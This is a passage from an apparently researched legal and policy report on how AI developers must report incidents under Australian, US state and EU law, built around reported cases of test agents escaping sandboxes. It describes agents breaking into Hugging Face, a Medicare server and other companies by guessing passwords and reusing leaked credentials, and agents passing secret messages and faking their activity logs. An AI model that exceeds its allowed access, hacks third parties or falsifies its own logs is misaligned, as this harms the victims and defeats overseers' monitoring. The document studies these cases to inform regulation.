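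The new rules will probably come too late to affect OpenAI's case. Albanese has called the breach minor, and the information the agent took was not especially sensitive. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

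### How other victims heard

Google was slow to tell the public about three break-ins by its Gemini model, which took place in May during hacking tests run by Irregular, the company that also ran Anthropic's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been much quicker to disclose their own incidents in July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two it found credentials in a public repository and used them.

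Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

| Case | When the developer knew | Delay in telling the victim | Delay in telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | By 12 August | 29 days | About six weeks; the Australian government announced it |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 20 July | None | One day |
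| Three organisations (Anthropic) | 24 July | Three days for two of them, longer for the third | Six days |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | Late July | Google has confirmed contact but gave no date | About seven weeks |

Anthropic's is the best standard of the four, since it told two of its victims on the next working day.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because the companies had suffered no harm. Google also did not regard them as misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, a spokesperson said that Google had notified authorities.

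This is a fair argument against announcing every such case, but it has no bearing on how soon to tell the victims. A company with a guessable password, or with credentials in a public repository, is exposed to the next intruder however well Gemini behaved. The argument is also not very convincing as a reason to keep this case from the public. Anthropic had published similar incidents from the same testing company seven weeks earlier, so Google would have revealed little by confirming its own, and other developers would have had a better idea of how common the problem was.

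### A model first notice

A developer could aim to send the first notice within 24 hours of confirming that its model had entered a real system. The notice should go to the head of security and a senior executive, with a telephone call to each. If nobody replies within a few hours, the developer should ring the national cyber agency. The notice needs seven things, most of which OpenAI's email contained in some form:

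1. A first sentence that admits the intrusion. For Services Australia, it might have read: "An AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into your Medicare statistics server." OpenAI began with a vulnerability instead.
2. The system's address, the times of the first and last known access with their time zone, and the internet addresses the model used. Security staff need these to search their logs. OpenAI identified the service, but the extracts that Information Age printed include no times.
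3. How the model got in, in enough detail for the owner to close the hole. OpenAI did this reasonably well. The most sensitive details can follow by a secure channel once someone has replied.
4. What the model read, copied, changed or left behind. OpenAI mentioned a small test file, which was useful because the agency could look for it.
5. What the developer has not yet established. "We have not finished checking whether the model copied credentials, so please treat them as exposed" would have served the agency better than a report of no evidence.
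6. What the developer has done so far, such as stopping the model and preserving its records, and what it advises the owner to do first.
7. The name and direct number of someone who can answer questions at any hour, the time of the next update, a list of the authorities the developer has told, and any plan to publish. With that last item, officials in Canberra would not have had to guess when OpenAI might make an announcement.

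## When a frontier developer must report in the United States

A developer whose model has broken into someone else's system may have to report it to a state government as well as to the victim. As of early December 2026, California is the only state with a law in force that requires such reports for the most capable AI models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and Congress has passed no comparable law. California officials concluded that their law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. They were right about most of the law's definition of a reportable incident, but one clause is open to argument.

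### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

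The incident also has to involve a frontier model. If one of the company's smaller models causes the incident, the law encourages a report but does not require one. A developer should therefore know how much computing power went into each of its models, including research prototypes, before anything goes wrong. It is arguable whether a model partway through training counts, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the required amount of computing power.

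### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
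3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

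The first three kinds all require harm to have happened. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

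Most of the Hugging Face incident is easy to classify under these definitions.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Nobody was hurt, so it makes no difference whether the agents reached any weights | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but the damage was nowhere near the required scale | No |
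| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or was injured | No |
| Deception of the developer | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the agency added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The law did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either.

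### Whether the deception clause applied

Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. It has several conditions, and the Hugging Face incident meets some of them fairly clearly. An agent that fakes its own activity log is deceiving whoever relies on the log to monitor it. But the METR and Redwood Research report describing the faked logs came out in late August, after Snow had given his view at the hearing.

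The exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that test was supposed to measure how well models could hack an assigned target, and nobody had asked them to escape or to deceive OpenAI. The agents had also been leaving messages during training runs in May, and a training run is not an evaluation. The exclusion much better fits another example in KQED's article, in which a researcher in April challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did.

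The last condition is harder to meet. One could argue that agents that evaded control and attacked another company without supervision had done two of the three things on the law's list, and that only the scale was missing. Cal OES could reply that the behaviour must make mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss materially more likely, and that searching for test answers does not show this. The law has no method for measuring the increase, so either reading is possible. The official conclusion is therefore sound for three of the four kinds of incident, but debatable for the last.

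Public debate has mostly been about whether SB 53 is too weak, rather than whether Cal OES misread it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

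OpenAI could face a penalty under SB 53 even if it had nothing to report, because a large frontier developer must also follow its own published safety framework and must not make misleading statements about doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this part of the law by releasing an earlier model without the safeguards its framework seemed to promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

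A developer that is unsure about the deception clause would do better to file. The report is short, it is exempt from California's public-records law, and the developer can amend it later.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for these reports. Members of the public can also use the portal, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports.

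If the developer finds that a critical safety incident has put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law is unclear on whether this replaces the report to Cal OES, so the safe course is to make both reports.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's network and is about to switch off equipment that keeps patients alive. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer, SB 53 would not strictly require the developer to report this until someone had been hurt. The developer should still call the hospital and the police immediately.

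Even without an incident, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the agency in writing. These summaries could give officials early warning of the kind of trouble OpenAI had in May and June, but the law does not require developers to list particular failures in them.

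A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders may learn from it whether anyone has used the system.

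### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The enacted text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and almost the same wording for its four kinds of critical safety incident. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which that state's governor signed in early July 2026.

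| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
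| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois does not require large developers to have a published safety framework or an independent audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's section on incident reporting has no such delay.

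The deadline's starting point could matter as much as its length. A Californian developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it has finished investigating. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking the facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. Such a delay would be harder to defend in New York or Illinois if the facts known at the time already supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred.

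A shorter deadline could also have made a difference in July. If OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal service, which it discovered on 5 July, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's deadline would have fallen on 20 July, by which time the damage was done. But since all three states use the same definitions, neither deadline would have applied to a takeover that hurt nobody, unless the deception clause covered it.

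New York has more freedom to fix this than the other two states. Its office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, though it probably could not redefine an incident by rule. The office has already opened its reporting portal, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

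California's SB 53 has an annual review, which covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Newsom's office has defended the law on the ground that it was designed to be updated, but the review does not have to cover what counts as a critical safety incident, which is the part that mattered in the Hugging Face case.

### The general laws that partly fill the federal gap

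No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. Several general laws apply to some incidents, but they protect investors, consumers or the owners of personal data, so they cover a runaway agent only when it affects one of those groups.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, according to CNA. A privately held developer has no such duty. Even a public developer might reasonably decide that a break-in at a small company was immaterial to its own shareholders, however serious it was for the victim.

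All 50 states have data breach laws that require companies to tell individuals, and sometimes regulators, when certain kinds of personal information have been exposed. Health and finance companies have similar federal duties. These laws could apply to a break-in by an AI agent, but a company cannot warn its customers about an intrusion it has not noticed. The organisations that Claude entered could start the notification process only after Anthropic told them.

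The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a developer that advertised its safeguards as reliable while concealing that agents had escaped them. But this power applies after the fact and does not give developers a reporting channel or deadline.

Computer-crime law creates no general duty to report either, and it is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and could have led to an indictment or sanctions. OpenAI's case differs because the statute requires intent. OpenAI meant its models to hack a test target, and there is no sign that it meant them to enter Hugging Face, though it may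 have been reckless to continue after earlier escapes.

OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED. No AI-specific law seems to have required it to do so.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system of incident reporting, independent audits and risk assessments. Its backers include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 23 July. In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Trahan's office has said that the bill would federalise the frontier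 safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A national law would leave the same gap if it used the same narrow definition of an incident.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a more direct bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This was almost a month before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about stolen weights, certain dangerous capabilities, or a model that tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill would cover most of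 what SB 53 leaves out, including the theft of weights before anyone is hurt.

Two other proposals are less about reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) dates the act to July. CNA also described a Senate proposal in September that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions.

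None of these proposals is law. Any that the current Congress does not pass before the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted on 1 December that it was still unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. For now, a developer should plan around the three state laws.

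### Whether to add near misses and internal failures

OpenAI now thinks SB 53 is too narrow. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

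As described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the request would require monitoring, with no mention of a duty to report what the monitoring finds. The definition also depends on a threat to a third party, so the takeover of OpenAI's own internal service might still not count. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal controls. The request came in the last days of California's legislative session and looked unlikely to succeed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure.

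SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and its reporting form must include a question about them. It mostly leaves out internal failures that have not hurt anyone. The July timeline is a good argument for including those failures. SB 53 would not have let Cal OES order OpenAI to stop its tests, but to report the 5 July takeover, someone at OpenAI would have had to ask what the agents had been doing and for how long. The leaders who did not know about the message board might then have learned of it before the company restarted the tests, or at least before the break-in.

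Reports of near misses could also reveal problems that several companies share. If Anthropic and Google had both reported their break-ins in late July, an agency could have seen that the same contractor, Irregular, had run the tests, and asked whether other developers had the same problem.

Whether a reporting duty would produce too many reports, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, depends on how the duty is worded. Anthropic's July search found only three break-ins, and a duty limited to cases like those would burden no one. A duty to report every attempt to evade oversight could produce far more reports. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million contained such an attempt, each billion runs would produce a thousand reports. Many would probably describe an agent that tried a blocked action and then gave up.

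Another objection is that mandatory reporting would deter testing. A company that tests its models harshly will find more failures, and if each one leads to a report, an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit, the easiest way to avoid trouble is to test less. California's deadline makes this worse because it starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. The risk of deterring testing is probably the best reason for SB 53 to exclude evaluations designed to elicit deception.

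But the objection applies mainly to behaviour that stays inside the test. Researchers should be free to test whether a model will try to escape from a sealed environment without reporting each attempt to the government. If an agent reaches a real company's servers, the intrusion is no less serious for the company because it began in a test. A developer that wants to avoid reporting such intrusions can build better barriers instead of running fewer tests.

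A workable rule could depend on which boundary the model crossed. Developers would have 72 hours to report a model's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if nobody was hurt. The same deadline would apply if someone stole a frontier model's weights or an agent took control of the developer's own infrastructure. Developers could count lesser attempts and describe the most informative ones in the quarterly summaries they already have to send. Companies would sometimes misjudge which attempts were minor, and some important warnings would reach officials too late because they were left for a quarterly summary. Even so, officials would learn much more than they do now without having to read thousands of reports.

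They would still need enough staff to read the reports they did get. New York has an advantage because its law charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the office that receives the reports.

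## When a provider must report in the European Union

OpenAI told European officials about the Hugging Face break-in before it told the public. California officials later concluded that their state's law didn't require a report, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act did. The Act has one set of reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. Both apply to the "provider", meaning whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name, including an American company that sells to Europeans.

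### What counts as a serious incident

A provider has to report a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a major disruption of critical infrastructure that nobody can reverse
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
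- serious harm to property or the environment

Like most of California's definition, this one requires harm to have happened, so a near miss does not count. The Act also has no equivalent of California's clause about a model that deceives its developer. But the European definition covers much smaller harms. Property damage does not have to reach a billion dollars, and a breach of fundamental rights can be enough even if nobody is physically hurt. It is unclear how small a harm can count because, as DLA Piper notes, the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

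The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems only advise people. If a hiring program ranks applicants from one ethnic group too low and a manager relies on the ranking to reject them, the program has indirectly led to discrimination. Its provider probably could not avoid reporting by blaming the manager.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents for providers of high-risk systems. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists examples of an incident or malfunction from the draft, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, so a system can malfunction without breaking down. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission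 does not appear to have issued one.

The draft may also be a poor fit for incidents that involve several AI systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single cause. One of its examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. In such a case, each provider could truthfully say that its system had worked as designed.

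### Reports about the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

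The Act does not specify how many days that allows, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act until formal technical standards exist. The Code's deadlines depend on the severity of the incident. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, uses a similar scale.

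| Event | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
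| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved | No fixed interval |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | A complete report must follow an incomplete one, but with no fixed date |

The Code's deadlines for reporting deaths and disrupted infrastructure apply even if the provider only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The first report should give the dates, the harm and the chain of events, identify the model, and describe the evidence and the provider's response. If the provider does not know something yet, it can say so. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause.

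The five-day deadline is the most relevant for runaway agents. It also applies to stolen weights, which a developer would not have to report in California until somebody was hurt. But a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results in Article 3(49) of the Act. A company whose weights were stolen would therefore have five days to report under the Code, yet could argue that the Act required no report because the theft had not yet harmed anyone. That argument would be weaker if the weights counted as the company's property.

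OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal service on 5 July. If it had treated the takeover as a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report would have been due on 10 July. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face the next day, so the AI Office would hardly have had time to prevent the break-in.

The Code also gives companies a reason to record near misses, although they do not have to report each one. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but the Code does in several places. For example, a company must reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. According to act legal, serious incident reports should also include any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses.

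### Reports about high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on how people use it. A program that screens job applicants can qualify, while a spam filter does not. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This authority is a national body that enforces product rules.

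artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the full text, which has two tests for when a report is due. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. These tests leave some room for argument. An event is a "serious incident" only if an AI system led to it, so a provider might claim that it was not aware of one until it had finished looking for the cause. But the 15-day limit would then do almost nothing, which is a good reason to start counting when the provider learns of the harm and has grounds to think its system was involved. For a death, the text is clearer and requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a link.

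The reporting period may also start before the provider knows about the incident, because the period under Article 73 runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March that its hiring program has been discriminating, and tells the provider on 10 March. If the period started when the employer found out, the provider has only until 16 March to report. A provider can protect itself by including in its contracts a short deadline for customers to tell it about such problems.

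Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report before it finishes its investigation. The provider must then assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, as retraining the model might. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must also notify the Commission. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only about fundamental rights, since separate rules cover deaths and injuries.

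The start date of Article 73 is less clear than its deadlines. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for a related duty, which requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights.

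But Article 73 may formally have taken effect on the original date, because it is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. This would make little practical difference if the rules that identify high-risk systems do not apply until later. Providers can probably plan for the new dates. The postponement does not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

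### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) cites a Commission official who said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the break-in, so its notice came well within five days. Anthropic took six days to publish, so it may have missed a five-day deadline, depending on when it contacted the Commission. A quick briefing from either company might not have included everything the Code requires in a first report.

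It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report. Nobody died, and there was no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the agents downloaded private code, which could be serious harm to property if confidential code counts as property and the loss was severe enough. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service. If they had used these to read employees' messages, the incident might have breached privacy rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

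OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

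Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. On 7 September, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, and Hennis took this to be about the wiki. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. If Euractiv is right, the omission is easier to defend than the silence about RubyGems, because the takeover of a dormant wiki is hard to fit into any part of the definition.

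### The dispute over the research exemption

Even if the break-in did enough harm, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the model responsible. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out this argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 55 applies only to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company has no duty to report an incident caused by a model it has never released, however serious the incident is.

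The facts partly support OpenAI. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the model. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an unreleased research model. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

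But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part in the break-in. OpenAI was certainly the provider of that model, so it could not rely on the exemption as easily. It might argue that, unlike the product it sold, the copy in the test had its usual safeguards switched off and was being used for research. That argument seems weaker than the one about the unreleased model, because customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol.

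Another argument for applying the Act is that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks linked to the development of their models, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* points out. The Code's reporting commitments also apply throughout a model's life, according to act legal. A company that already sells advanced models might therefore have to manage the risks of developing the next one. This fits a theory from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

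Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents did reach the real world. However, the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside one. The exception therefore does little to help the Commission unless a court is willing to include tests that reach the real world unintentionally.

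The case for applying Article 55 is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol and weakest for an unreleased model acting alone. If the courts accept the narrow reading, the Act will not cover testing before release, when developers are most likely to switch off safeguards. A company could then have to report damage caused by an older model it had released, but not damage caused by the stronger model it was testing as a replacement.

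### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission has not said publicly how it would resolve these disputes, but it has acted as if it has some authority over the incidents. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq reports that one set, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name.

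Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

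These requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies, perhaps that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

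The dates, as well as the exemption, could complicate a formal case. The break-in happened in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaching it. OpenAI might argue that the new powers do not cover what it did before August. The Commission could try to avoid this by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

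The AI Office also has limited capacity. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more. The staff will have plenty of other work, since the Office supervises companies' compliance with copyright rules and takes confidential tips through a new whistleblower tool, described in *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express).

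### What the Code, the guidance and the fines can compel

The Commission cannot fine a company just for missing a deadline in the Code, because the Code is voluntary. It can fine the company for breaching Article 55, and would probably treat a missed deadline as evidence of undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed the Code, according to Soares, but Meta has not. Meta must still report serious incidents without undue delay, though it has more room to argue about what counts as undue. Without the Code, a company could try to defend a delay like OpenAI's in the Medicare case as necessary.

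The Commission's guidance explains how officials interpret the Act, so companies have good reason to follow it. But it does not bind the courts, and the European Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A company could follow a final version of the Article 73 guidelines exactly and still lose in court, or ignore it and win. Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote that these guidelines would become binding in August 2026, which overstates their legal force.

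The maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The same limit applies if a company ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

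These powers might make companies more reluctant to admit problems. To reduce that reluctance, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should encourage a company to report when it is unsure whether an event meets the definition. But the Code does not rule out penalties for the safety failure behind the event, so a company that expects a large fine may still want to keep quiet.

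A report also does not guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require anyone outside the company to examine an incident. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study its models after the Hugging Face break-in, but another company could submit only its own account of the cause, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to believe it.

### When personal data is involved

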